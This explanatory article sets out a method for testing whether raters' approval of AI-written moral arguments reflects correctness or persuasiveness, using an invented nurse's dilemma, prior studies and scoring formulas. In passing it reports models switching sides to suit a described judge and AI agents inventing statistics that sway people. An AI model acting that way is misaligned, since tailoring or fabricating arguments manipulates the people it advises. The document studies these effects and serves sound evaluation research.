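# Both-Sides Persuasion Tests: Checking Whether Approval of AI Moral Arguments Tracks Correctness or Persuasiveness

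## Why high ratings for a moral answer can mislead

A both-sides persuasion test checks whether people's approval of an AI system's moral arguments is good evidence that those arguments reach the right conclusion. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) argues for one answer to a moral dilemma and then, separately, for the opposite answer. Raters judge each argument. If most raters accept whichever argument they read, their approval is a poor guide to which answer is correct.

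Both-sides persuasion tests examine rating-based validation, which treats approval from lay people, ethicists or other models as evidence that an AI's answer is correct. Researchers have relied on it largely because moral questions seldom have an agreed answer to check the advice against. This has some practical importance because people already take moral and personal advice from AI. More than half of the UK adults who had asked AI personal or relationship questions found it more helpful than their friends or family, according to an October 2026 poll covered in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

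### Studies that took ratings as a sign of expertise

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. Nine hundred raters judged advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In a companion study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations from an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, slightly above those of other participants. The preprint concluded from these results that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The journal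 version's title refers to "perceived" expertise, which is closer to what the scores measured.

A year earlier, Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke of the Wharton School had run a similar contest with a wider range of judges, reported in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023). They took 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after OpenAI had finished training the version of GPT-4 they used. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies as a style guide and adjusted the prompt until its answers resembled his in length and layout. The raters were 100 people from the online platform Prolific, 90 MBA students, and 18 experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics). Some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7, imagining that they faced the dilemma themselves. Others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one. The raters were not told which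 advice came from GPT-4.

| Raters | Mean usefulness, Appiah | Mean usefulness, GPT-4 | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Only the online participants' preference for GPT-4 was statistically significant. The experts' high averages come from only 60 ratings by six people, because the other experts chose between texts instead.

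Several other teams have reported similar results. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues took 50 questions from ten newspaper columns and found that raters preferred GPT-4's answers to the columnists' on balance, completeness, empathy, helpfulness and overall quality. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) that 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of human writers on almost every dimension.

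These results all come from older models. The GPT-4 version in the Wharton study dates from March 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Much stronger systems have since replaced both, so the figures do not measure what current models can do. Better models do not remove the difficulty with the method, and may well make it worse, since a more capable writer can presumably make a better case for a wrong answer too.

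### What the ratings leave open

In each of these studies, raters saw only one answer from the model per dilemma. A high score has at least two possible explanations. The raters may have recognised that the answer was right, or they may have liked how well it was argued and would have rated the opposite answer just as highly if the model had argued for it equally well. The data cannot separate these explanations, because nobody asked the model to write the opposite answer.

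Comparing the model with a human columnist does little to show whether raters approve of its conclusion or of how it argues. One of the Wharton dilemmas came from a man who had hidden from his spouse of ten years a trust fund that paid $25,000 a month. GPT-4 encouraged him to disclose it. If the columnist, Appiah, also favoured disclosure, then a rater who preferred GPT-4's text was preferring its argument or prose style, not its conclusion. If he advised otherwise, the choice might reflect the conclusion, the argument or both. A usefulness score does not distinguish between these cases.

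In Howe's first survey, ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142. The team ran a second survey with answers of matching length, and respondents still preferred ChatGPT, so length can't be the whole explanation. Other features of the writing are harder to equalise. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which could explain part of its advantage, according to The Decoder. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni's team, attributes the higher ratings to style. Terwiesch and Meincke themselves suggest that GPT-4 may have scored well because its training rewarded agreeable answers.

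Wharton researchers Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) acknowledge in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the journal version of their work, that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together. They leave separating the two to future research. Terwiesch had said earlier, in an interview for Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that an adviser skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that the advice is good.

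Approval can also change for reasons unrelated to an answer's merits. Meincke's team added an experiment with 642 online participants. Those who read both texts without knowing the sources chose the AI's 53.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who read the same texts with the sources labelled. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found something similar in *A moral Turing test*, which used texts from people and from GPT-3.5 models. Overall, participants agreed less with judgements they believed came from a machine, whether or not a machine had written them.

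Ratings still have some value. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had 590 people compare answers to published moral vignettes, and all six models did as well as or better than lay people. When the team wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the important facts. So models can score poorly when the task exposes a weakness. But the same study also shows how easy it is to use persuasiveness as a measure of quality. To represent people fairly on the published vignettes, the researchers selected the best human answer to each, and when several were adequate, they chose the one with "the most extensive and persuasive moral justifications".

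### The nurse's dilemma and four terms

An invented case helps separate the relevant ideas. A nurse is caring for a man who has a day or two to live. His son died in a car crash that morning, but the man does not know, and he asks the nurse whether his son is coming to visit. Should the nurse tell him the news or withhold it?

*Correctness* is a property of the conclusion. "The nurse should tell him" is correct if the moral reasons in the case, properly weighed, support telling him, regardless of how well anyone has argued for it.

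*Persuasiveness* is an argument's power to convince readers of its conclusion. In their research review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2024) define persuasion broadly as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This covers both open appeals to evidence and reason and covert manipulation. They doubt that a sharp line always divides the two, since a selective choice of true facts can fall on either side. An argument for withholding the news might contain no false sentence and still lead readers to the wrong conclusion.

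*Approval* means that a rater accepts the conclusion an argument defends, and the approval rate is the share of raters who do. The studies above mostly measured things close to approval, not approval itself. Someone might find the case for withholding thoughtful, trustworthy and useful to a nurse in that position, and still think the nurse should tell. Finding an adviser convincing also differs from acting on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, to another person or to nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

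*Reflective endorsement* is what a person would accept after fuller information and careful thought. Jones and Bergen describe an ideal version, in which no further reflection would change the person's judgement. They also pass on a more practical check from earlier work on truthful AI, which is whether one would significantly change one's mind after a day of independent research. Ratings usually fall far short of either standard. The online participants in the Wharton study had up to ten dilemmas, and their median time for the whole task was 20 minutes when scoring single texts and 29 when choosing between two. That is two or three minutes per dilemma, including reading. The experts took three or four. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that a hurried reader may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length, and that there is no good reason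 to trust the average of such readers over him. People can reflect carefully and still be wrong, but reflective endorsement is surely better evidence of correctness than a quick score.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Misleading ratings would matter less if researchers could check a model's moral conclusions against known answers and treat the ratings as a separate measure of style. They can come close to this for some moral questions, because nearly everyone who has thought about them agrees. Most dilemmas worth taking to an adviser lack that agreement. Terwiesch and Meincke measured usefulness because they thought most ethical dilemmas have no unique best solution.

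Consulting specialists does not produce an answer key either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. For each training case, the ethicist scored the possible responses on four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and then marked one response as right. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could approximate what its own trainer would say. Medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. In the nurse's case, respect for the man's autonomy seems to favour telling him, while avoiding harm seems to favour not telling him. Two competent ethicists could agree on every fact and still weigh these duties differently.

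A majority vote doesn't establish which moral answer is correct. Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. We can recognize those mistakes in mathematics, but any mistakes the majority makes in ethics are much harder to find.

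Some recent work does not rely on approval. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, took 100 dilemmas from a set for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing what a good analysis should consider. They asked models to write their own schemes and had an automated judge check the overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84% of the philosophers' content, GPT-5.4 88% and Claude Opus 4.6 89%. This is evidence that models can identify what matters in a dilemma, and it does not depend on raters liking an answer. It is weaker evidence that models reach the right verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model, captured 86%, so the measure barely separates strong models from weak ones. A list of considerations also leaves open how to weigh them, and a model that can list the reasons on every side of the nurse's case could use them to argue for either conclusion. Joshua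 May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind on a plan for better tests, told UAB Reporter (2026) that talk of "moral expertise" presumes a capacity for which no tests yet exist.

### Asking the model to argue both sides

A both-sides test supplies the answer that the rating studies left out. A researcher instructs the model to argue that the nurse should tell the man about his son. The model might write that the man asked a direct question, that he is in his last days and the news concerns his own family, and that a kind evasion would deprive him of the chance to grieve or to say something he wants said. In a fresh conversation, the researcher instructs the same model to argue that the nurse should withhold the news. It might write that the man can only suffer from knowing, that he will not live long enough for his grief to ease, and that a duty of honesty does not oblige anyone to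 volunteer every painful truth. The model has to defend its assigned side whatever it would have answered by itself. Raters then report whether they accept each argument's conclusion.

Suppose most raters accept the argument for telling and most reject the argument for withholding. Skilful writing was evidently not enough to make raters accept whichever side it argued, so the ratings contain some information about the conclusion. It is less clear whether the raters recognised the better answer or already believed so firmly that patients always deserve the truth that no argument would have changed their minds.

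Suppose instead that most raters accept the argument for telling and most also accept the argument for withholding, a result called double approval. The two conclusions are incompatible, so at least one majority has endorsed a wrong answer, but researchers cannot tell which from the approval figures. A researcher who had collected ratings for only one of the arguments, whichever it was, would have reported a success.

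Raters might also reject both arguments, perhaps because the arguments were poor or the case seemed to have too little detail to judge. The results will probably often be less clear-cut, with a majority approving each argument but a clearly larger majority approving the one for telling. Interpreting that pattern takes some arithmetic.

Users can get arguments for both sides of a moral question even when nobody tells the model to take a side. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that in December 2022, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on the wording of the prompt.

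The idea behind the test appears in Jones and Bergen's review, which deals with persuasion in general rather than ethics. They wanted to know whether truth has an advantage over falsehood when language models argue, but for many important claims the truth is itself in dispute. They suggested asking whether people can be persuaded toward either side of the same issue. If one conversation with a model could convince someone that 2 + 2 equals 4, and another could convince someone that it does not, there is cause for concern, whichever answer is correct. This makes the test appealing for moral questions, because researchers can run it on the nurse's dilemma without knowing what the nurse ought to do.

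Jones and Bergen infer that if a model can persuade people either way, its persuasive power must be insensitive to the truth. That seems a little too strong. Both arguments might persuade people, but the one for the true side might persuade them more. The truth would then have some influence, though not enough to protect a reader who saw only the argument for the false side. A careful test therefore has to check whether both arguments persuade people and compare how much each one does.

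## Preparing the dilemmas, the arguments and the rating questions

Comparing two arguments means little if the texts differ in anything besides the side they take. Most mistakes happen before rating begins, in choosing the dilemmas, instructing the model and wording the questions.

### Choosing the dilemmas

A useful set of dilemmas mixes contested cases, on which thoughtful people divide, with consensus cases, on which nearly everyone agrees. When people have no settled view, a decent argument can probably move them either way, so in a test with only hard cases, approval of both sides' arguments would show little more than that the cases were hard. Raters would look immovable if all the cases were easy. The set also needs known-answer items, which have an established answer and show whether raters can reject a conclusion that is certainly wrong.

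MoralChoice, a public collection of 1,367 moral scenarios, can supply both consensus and contested cases. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built it to survey language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also uses it. Each scenario briefly describes a situation and gives two possible actions. One action is clearly preferable in the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as one where a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. The other 680 scenarios are high-ambiguity, with no clearly preferable action. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist.

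The "low-ambiguity" label is better supported than the "high-ambiguity" label. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 candidate scenarios for the low-ambiguity set, and three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable. They were unanimous about 90% of the time, and the researchers dropped scenarios that the majority found ambiguous. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 more, and filtered these themselves. They had annotators record which moral rules each action broke, but didn't ask them which action they preferred.

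Some of the supposedly contested items don't look very contested. In one, a friend who has already completed papers for several other students offers to help with yours for a price, and you can pay or decline. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reused the collection, notes that even high-ambiguity scenarios have one action closer to common sense. Its example is a driver who has badly injured a deer and can kill it to end its pain or drive away. A researcher who wants contested cases should first ask a separate group for verdicts, without showing them any arguments, and keep only the cases where the group splits, say, 70 to 30 or more evenly.

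The low-ambiguity set also needs sorting. One item gives a surgeon the option of making a critical mistake during an operation, which nobody can do by choice and no model can sensibly defend. Better consensus cases have a wrong option that can be plausibly argued for, such as the one where an amateur marathon runner could take a shortcut unnoticed. At least seven of the 28 models in the original survey strongly preferred the shortcut.

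The two sets also differ in length. High-ambiguity descriptions average 36 words and low-ambiguity ones 15, so raters might respond differently because they know more about the case, regardless of its ambiguity. Rewriting the shorter descriptions to a similar length would remove this difference. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) favoured MoralChoice partly because its dilemmas, unlike the trolley problem, had not been widely discussed online, which lowers the risk of memorised answers. However, the collection has been public since 2023, so it makes sense to add some new cases.

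An experiment between models suggests how much the mix of scenarios could matter. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), one model tried to talk another out of its first choice. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku's probability of choosing a given action moved by an average of 0.49 in high-ambiguity scenarios and 0.06 in low-ambiguity ones. The researchers chose Haiku because it was easy to persuade, and both models are now old. Human raters may well show a smaller gap, but a test that used only one kind of scenario could still give a very misleading average.

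Known-answer items need a basis other than agreement among annotators, which does not prove that an answer is right. Arithmetic, logic and settled facts all work, and the items can keep a setting similar to that of the dilemmas. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Should a nurse tell someone who has tested positive, and about whom nothing else is known, that they probably have the disease? No, because about 98% of positive results come from healthy people. This item is useful because the wrong answer is easy to argue for. If nearly everyone in a pilot gets an item right without help, it mostly tests what raters already know.

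### Wording the two conclusions

MoralChoice asks respondents which action they would take, but people can say what they would do without claiming that it is right. For a both-sides test, the researcher therefore has to turn each action into a moral claim, and the wording determines whether approving both claims is a contradiction.

Comparative wording ensures that the two opposing claims can't both be true. One claim is "All things considered, the nurse has more reason to tell him than to withhold the news", and the other is the reverse. Claims about what is permissible can both be true, because the nurse may be permitted to do either. "The nurse should tell him" and "The nurse should withhold the news" normally conflict, but some philosophers think a person can face two incompatible obligations at once. Both comparative claims would be false if the reasons were evenly balanced, so raters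 need an option for that.

Raters also look for a third option, such as the nurse asking the man how much he wants to know or fetching a doctor to decide. The description should rule these out, perhaps by saying that the man has asked directly, nobody else is available and the nurse has to answer now. If many raters in a pilot comment that the nurse should do something else, the description needs revising.

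Small changes of wording can also shift the answers. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) put the same three sacrificial dilemmas to 660 people using seven different moral terms. Terms that drew attention to the utilitarian nature of the action led to harsher judgements. They call the differences subtle but relevant to method. An earlier comparison, from 2010, found only small effects. A both-sides test can easily guard against wording effects by using the same sentence for each side and changing only the action.

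### Producing a matched pair of arguments

The same model should write both texts, in separate conversations, from a template in which only the assigned side changes. The prompts in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) are a reasonable starting point. They instruct each side to stay under about 200 words per turn, use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, and never concede.

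Those prompts also described the judge, which a both-sides test should avoid. When the researchers let models choose a side and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's usual answer, the models often switched to the side that suited the judge. They rarely switched without the description. In a both-sides test, a model that knows about its raters might similarly tailor one argument to them more than the other.

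The template should also specify whether each text discusses the opposing view. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments from 2022 to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues report that explanations which refute the alternative persuade more than explanations which only support the chosen option. If only one side's text answers objections, that may cause a difference in approval. It is also safer to generate several texts for each side and use all of them, because a single text may happen to be weak, and a researcher who picks the best one is already judging persuasiveness.

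The arguments for both sides need to follow the same honesty rule. Jones and Bergen treat deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs, and a rule against it is fairly easy to write. It would forbid adding facts to the case, inventing research or misdescribing the alternative. Subtler manipulation is harder to forbid because any advocate has to be selective, so the rule should probably let each argument leave things out.

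Invented facts matter because much of an argument's persuasiveness comes from the facts it cites. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chatbot's persuasive effect fell by more than half when researchers told it to argue without facts or evidence. In another, AI agents told to make up plausible statistics changed people's positions more than ordinary human arguments did. A fictitious study of grief in dying patients could easily determine how raters judge the nurse's case, so someone should check every factual claim before raters see the texts.

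Readers who do not know which side each text was assigned should then say which conclusion it defends. This check matters because Noels and colleagues cite research in which larger models' persuasiveness depended largely on a "task completion" score, which measured whether arguments were coherent, on topic and for the assigned side. If readers keep misidentifying the texts that argue for withholding, or describe them as undecided, low approval for withholding reflects the model's failure to make the case.

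The same readers can compare how detailed and committed the two texts are. Anthropic's related test for politics gives a model paired prompts from opposing viewpoints and scores how evenly it responds (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Scores ranged from 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Llama 4 (Fortune, 2025). Newer models have replaced these, but the range is a reason to check each model instead of assuming that it argues both sides equally well. One automated grader is not enough. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that its two grader models weighted the criteria differently, with Claude placing more emphasis on comparable substance and presentation.

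Sometimes the model will refuse to argue a side. Scherrer and colleagues met refusals on a small number of scenarios and overcame them with a firmer instruction, which was reasonable for a survey. In a both-sides test, the researcher should record the first refusal even if a second prompt succeeds, and report how many dilemmas lack a text for one side. Models may be most likely to refuse to argue for the least defensible conclusions. Dropping those dilemmas without reporting it would leave the ones where both sides sound plausible, and so make double approval look more common than it is.

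### The model's own answer

Before assigning sides, the researcher should find out what the model answers when nobody tells it what to argue. One reply is not enough, because the wording of the question and the order of the options both affect it. Scherrer and colleagues used three question formats, each with the two actions in both orders, and sampled each of the six resulting versions several times. If *k* of the *M* samples of a version favour an action, the model's score for that action is the average of *k/M* over the six versions.

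Suppose a model answers each of six versions ten times. It chooses telling all ten times in each of the three versions that list telling first, and four times in each of the three that list withholding first. Its score for telling is (3 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.7. But the model mostly chooses withholding when withholding is listed first, so the researcher should look at the versions separately before treating 0.7 as a moderate preference for telling.

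Carro and colleagues used a simpler procedure to find what they call a model's prior belief. They asked each question five times, took the most common answer and checked it against a paraphrased version of the question. They began with 300 questions, 200 of them from MoralChoice, and were left with 145 after discarding every question on which any of their four models gave inconsistent answers.

The four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated one another on these questions, each arguing both positions. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the debates and judged which position was right. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. The same was true in the single-advocate format, in which one model argues for one side and answers the judge's questions.

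Ratings of argument quality, by contrast, favored the arguments models made against their own answers. The researchers gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's own answer and one against it, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more.

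Carro and colleagues suggest that the better quality scores might reflect something like what happens in people, who have to work harder to lie and often tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI. Perhaps the less obvious answer needs more explaining. The persuasion result could also have another explanation. If the judge already tended to share the debaters' answers, the debaters would win more often on their own side without arguing any better. Across repeated sessions on the same question, the judge chose the same position 78% of the time with a single advocate and about 85% of the time in debates, whichever model was arguing. All the judges were models, so human raters may respond differently.

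In a both-sides test, researchers should therefore report whether each assigned side matches the model's own answer. If the model favours telling and the argument for telling wins more approval, telling may be the better conclusion, the model may argue more persuasively for its own answer, or the raters may have favoured telling from the start. Verdicts from people who read no argument can help check whether raters already favoured telling. Ratings of how well argued a response is are an unreliable substitute for approval, since the quality results show that the two measures can point in opposite directions.

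### What to ask the raters

Four questions sound similar enough for researchers to confuse them. Here is how they would apply to the nurse's dilemma.

| Question | What it measures | Is a high score for both sides contradictory? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this well argued? | Argument quality | No. Two opposing lawyers can both argue well. |
| How persuasive is this? | Perceived persuasiveness | No. A rater may find both texts powerful and accept only one conclusion, or neither. |
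| Is this conclusion correct? | Approval | Yes, if the two conclusions cannot both be true. |
| What is your own verdict: tell, withhold, or neither is better? | The rater's view after reading | Yes, if most readers of each text choose the side it defends. |

The approval question measures the approval rate directly, but it asks for a yes or no to a single conclusion, and people who are unsure may say yes to be agreeable. The verdict question names both actions, so raters can't simply agree. It can also be put to people who have read no argument, which makes it the right question for measuring a persuasion effect. A good test asks for the verdict first, approval second and argument quality last, so that praising the writing does not influence the verdict. If many more raters approve of the conclusion than give it as their own verdict, some of the approval is probably politeness or carelessness.

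On the verdict and approval questions, groups of raters may contradict each other even if no individual rater is inconsistent. For example, 70% of one group might say that the nurse should share the news, while 70% of another say that the nurse should withhold it.

### Why "how persuasive is this?" is a poor substitute

People's ratings of how persuasive a text is may not reliably predict its effect. Designers of health campaigns often use such ratings to choose between draft messages. In *Message pretesting using assessments of expected or perceived persuasiveness* (2018), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message that people rated as more persuasive was more effective in only 58% of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

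Other evidence looks more favourable to ratings of perceived effectiveness. Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that the ratings are valuable for designing campaigns. Analyses of responses to fear appeals in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* also favour the view that perceived effectiveness leads to actual persuasion.

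These findings are compatible with O'Keefe's 58%, because a correlation across people does not show which of two messages works better. O'Keefe later made this point himself, correcting his earlier reasoning. In a small invented example, two people read the argument for telling, rate its persuasiveness at 50 and 70 out of 100, and rate their agreement with its conclusion at 60 and 80. Two others read the argument for withholding, rate its persuasiveness at 60 and 80, and rate their agreement at 50 and 70. Across the four people the correlation is 0.6, stronger than in the meta-analysis. Yet the argument for withholding has a higher average persuasiveness rating (70 against 60) and a lower average agreement rating (60 against 70).

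This research mostly concerns campaign messages, and people may respond differently to moral arguments from language models. But a both-sides test compares two texts, and perceived persuasiveness did badly at that task. Noels and colleagues report that asking a model to predict persuasiveness is no more reliable, since in one study such predictions correlated poorly with how much people changed their minds. Researchers can include a question about perceived persuasiveness, but it should not replace the verdict.

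### Who reads what, and when

For the main result, each rater should see only one side of any dilemma. A rater can still judge many dilemmas, with a coin toss deciding the side each time. Noels and colleagues report that most experiments on persuasion by language models also show each participant only one type of message. This design keeps one text from affecting responses to another and makes the purpose of the study harder to guess.

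Giving the same rater both sides needs fewer people and allows a direct comparison, but the results are harder to interpret. Someone who accepts telling after the first text and withholding after the second may have changed their mind rather than contradicted themselves. Reading both sides may also improve people's judgement, which could help counter one-sided persuasion but would make this design a poor way to measure it.

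If researchers do include such a group, half should read the argument for telling first and half should read the argument for withholding first. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran with a fixed speaking order, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Part of that advantage may have come from the chance to answer the first speaker, which separately written texts don't provide, but balancing the order is easy. The order of the answer options should vary as well.

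Several further controls show what the argument itself contributes:

- **No argument.** These raters read the dilemma and give a verdict. Without them, approval is hard to interpret. Noels and colleagues cite a propaganda experiment in which about 44% of readers agreed with the thesis of an article written by GPT-3. The figure means more once one knows that 24% agreed without reading anything.
- **Verdict only.** These raters see the AI's recommendation with no reasons. If the bare recommendation moves people as much as the full argument, they are deferring to the adviser or going along with a suggestion. Each side needs its own verdict-only group.
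- **Prior verdicts.** Asking raters for a verdict before they read an argument shows who changed their mind and in which direction. It may also make them defend their first answer or guess what the study is about. Asking only a random half of the raters makes it possible to check for this.
- **Delayed re-rating.** A week or more later, the researcher asks for the verdict again without showing the text. If support for the assigned side has faded, the first response was probably a reaction to the writing.

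Raters can stick with a verdict after a delay without having thought it through. Noels and colleagues describe several experiments in which part of a chatbot's effect on political attitudes lasted a month or more. If the argument for telling and the argument for withholding both have lasting effects, ratings collected after a delay show only that the persuasion lasted. Asking raters to discuss the case or look for counterarguments during the delay would be more informative, because their later verdicts would be closer to reflective endorsement.

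If more raters abandon the withholding text than the telling text, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable despite random assignment, so the researcher should report dropouts for each group. Some raters will have spent a week believing something false because of the study. After the last rating, the researcher should therefore tell everyone that the model was instructed which side to argue, and show them the opposing argument and the correct answers to the known-answer items.

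### A specification for the nurse's dilemma

The numbers below are reasonable defaults, and a pilot may show that some of them need changing.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Case | A man has a day or two to live. His son died in a crash that morning. He does not know, and asks the nurse directly whether his son is coming. Nobody else is available and the nurse must answer now. |
| Conclusions | "All things considered, the nurse should tell him that his son has died", and "All things considered, the nurse should withhold the news that his son has died". |
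| Companion items | Ten contested cases, ten consensus cases and ten known-answer items, all tried out first on people who read no arguments. |
| Model's own answer | Ten samples from each of six question versions, before the model gets an assigned side. |
| Arguments | Five texts per side from the same model, each in a new conversation, 180 to 220 words long. Each answers one objection. The prompt does not describe the raters. |
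| Honesty rule | No new facts about the man, no invented research, and no misdescription of the other option. Leaving out opposing reasons is allowed. |
| Checks | Three readers who do not know the assignments identify each text's side and compare detail and commitment. A fourth person checks factual claims. The report includes all refusals. |
| Main groups | Argument for telling; argument for withholding. |
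| Control groups | No argument; recommendation to tell without reasons; recommendation to withhold without reasons. |
| Questions, in order | Own verdict (tell, withhold, neither is better); whether the conclusion is correct, for everyone who saw a recommendation or an argument; whether the text is well argued, for those who read one. |
| Prior verdict | From a random half of the raters in the two main groups. |
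| Follow-up | The verdict question again after seven days, then a full explanation of the study. |

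## Scoring the test: how much approval can reveal

A both-sides test produces two approval rates for each dilemma, *a* for one assigned side and *b* for the other. Suppose 80% of raters who read the argument for telling the dying man agree that the nurse should tell him, and 74% of those who read the argument for withholding agree that the nurse should withhold. These figures and all later ones for the nurse's dilemma are hypothetical.

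No standard scoring rule seems to exist for results like these, so the formulas below are original. They use only school algebra and closely resemble measures from research on false news and AI oversight.

### How far the arguments moved people

Excess approval is the sum of the two rates minus 100 percentage points, or *a* + *b* − 1 with the rates written as fractions. In the nurse's case it is 80 + 74 − 100 = 54 points. If raters had to choose between telling and withholding, excess approval is also the persuasion effect, and the proof takes two lines:

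1. Among readers of the argument for telling, a share *a* choose telling. Among readers of the argument for withholding, a share *b* choose withholding, so 1 − *b* choose telling.
2. The difference between the two groups is therefore *a* − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1.

So 80% of one group and 26% of the other think the nurse should tell. A coin toss decided who read which text, so the 54-point difference comes from the texts, apart from sampling error.

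The control groups show where those points came from. Suppose 55% of people who read no argument choose telling. Then the argument for telling added 25 points to its side, and the argument for withholding, which started from 45%, added 29 to its own. The two gains would sum to 54 points at any starting figure, because that figure cancels out. The argument for withholding changed more verdicts, and the argument for telling ended six points ahead only because more people favoured telling from the start.

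Suppose also that 62% choose telling after seeing only a recommendation to tell, and 52% choose withholding after seeing only a recommendation to withhold. The bare recommendations then account for 14 points of excess approval, and the model's reasons account for the other 40.

If raters can also answer that neither option is better, the proof needs a small change, because a rater who doesn't choose withholding may not choose telling either. Counting each "neither" answer as half a vote for each side fixes this. The sum then equals the average of two persuasion effects, one on the share of raters who choose telling and one on the share who choose withholding.

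This fix doesn't work for ratings of argument quality. The proof relies on the fact that a rater who rejects one conclusion has accepted the other, but a rater who calls one case badly argued needn't call the other well argued. If 80% of readers call the case for telling well argued and 74% say the same of the case for withholding, the sum is again 154%, but possibly nobody changed their mind.

A yes-or-no approval question can overstate persuasion, because some people agree with almost anything. Suppose raters are evenly divided on the nurse's case and neither text changes any verdicts, but a fifth of raters say yes to whatever conclusion they see. Each side then gets 60% approval (the 20% plus half of the remaining 80%), and excess approval is 20 points without any persuasion. Survey researchers call this habit acquiescence bias. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* re-examines experiments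 that measured it by randomly giving people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions. It traces one of the original findings to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and concludes that attention checks alone do not fully solve the problem. It is therefore safer to calculate excess approval twice, once from the approval question and once from raters' own verdicts, and to treat only the verdict figure as persuasion.

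### A ceiling on how often approval is right

Excess approval measures how much the arguments moved people, not how often the conclusions they approve are correct. The approval rates do limit how often those conclusions can be correct if we assume that exactly one of the two is correct (some philosophers would dispute this for some dilemmas). The wrong side's approval rate is then either *a* or *b*, so it is at least the smaller of the two. In the nurse's case, at least 74% of the people who read an argument for the wrong conclusion accepted it, whichever conclusion that was.

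Suppose equal numbers of raters read each side. For every 100 raters per side, there are 80 + 74 = 154 approvals, of which at most 80 are for the correct conclusion. So the probability that an approved conclusion is correct is at most 80/154, or 52%. If the approval rates had been 80% and 20%, the limit would have been 80/100, or 80%.

The same reasoning covers a whole set of dilemmas, as long as a coin toss assigns the sides and each dilemma gets the same number of raters:

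ceiling = sum of max(*a*, *b*) ÷ sum of [max(*a*, *b*) + min(*a*, *b*)]

Summing has to come before dividing, because dilemmas with more approvals count for more. For a set containing the two examples above, the ceiling is 160/254, or 63%, not the 66% you get by averaging 52% and 80%.

The calculation doesn't use an answer key, so its result is only an upper bound, which raters reach if they favour the correct side every time. If they favour the wrong side every time, the smaller rate replaces the larger one in the numerator.

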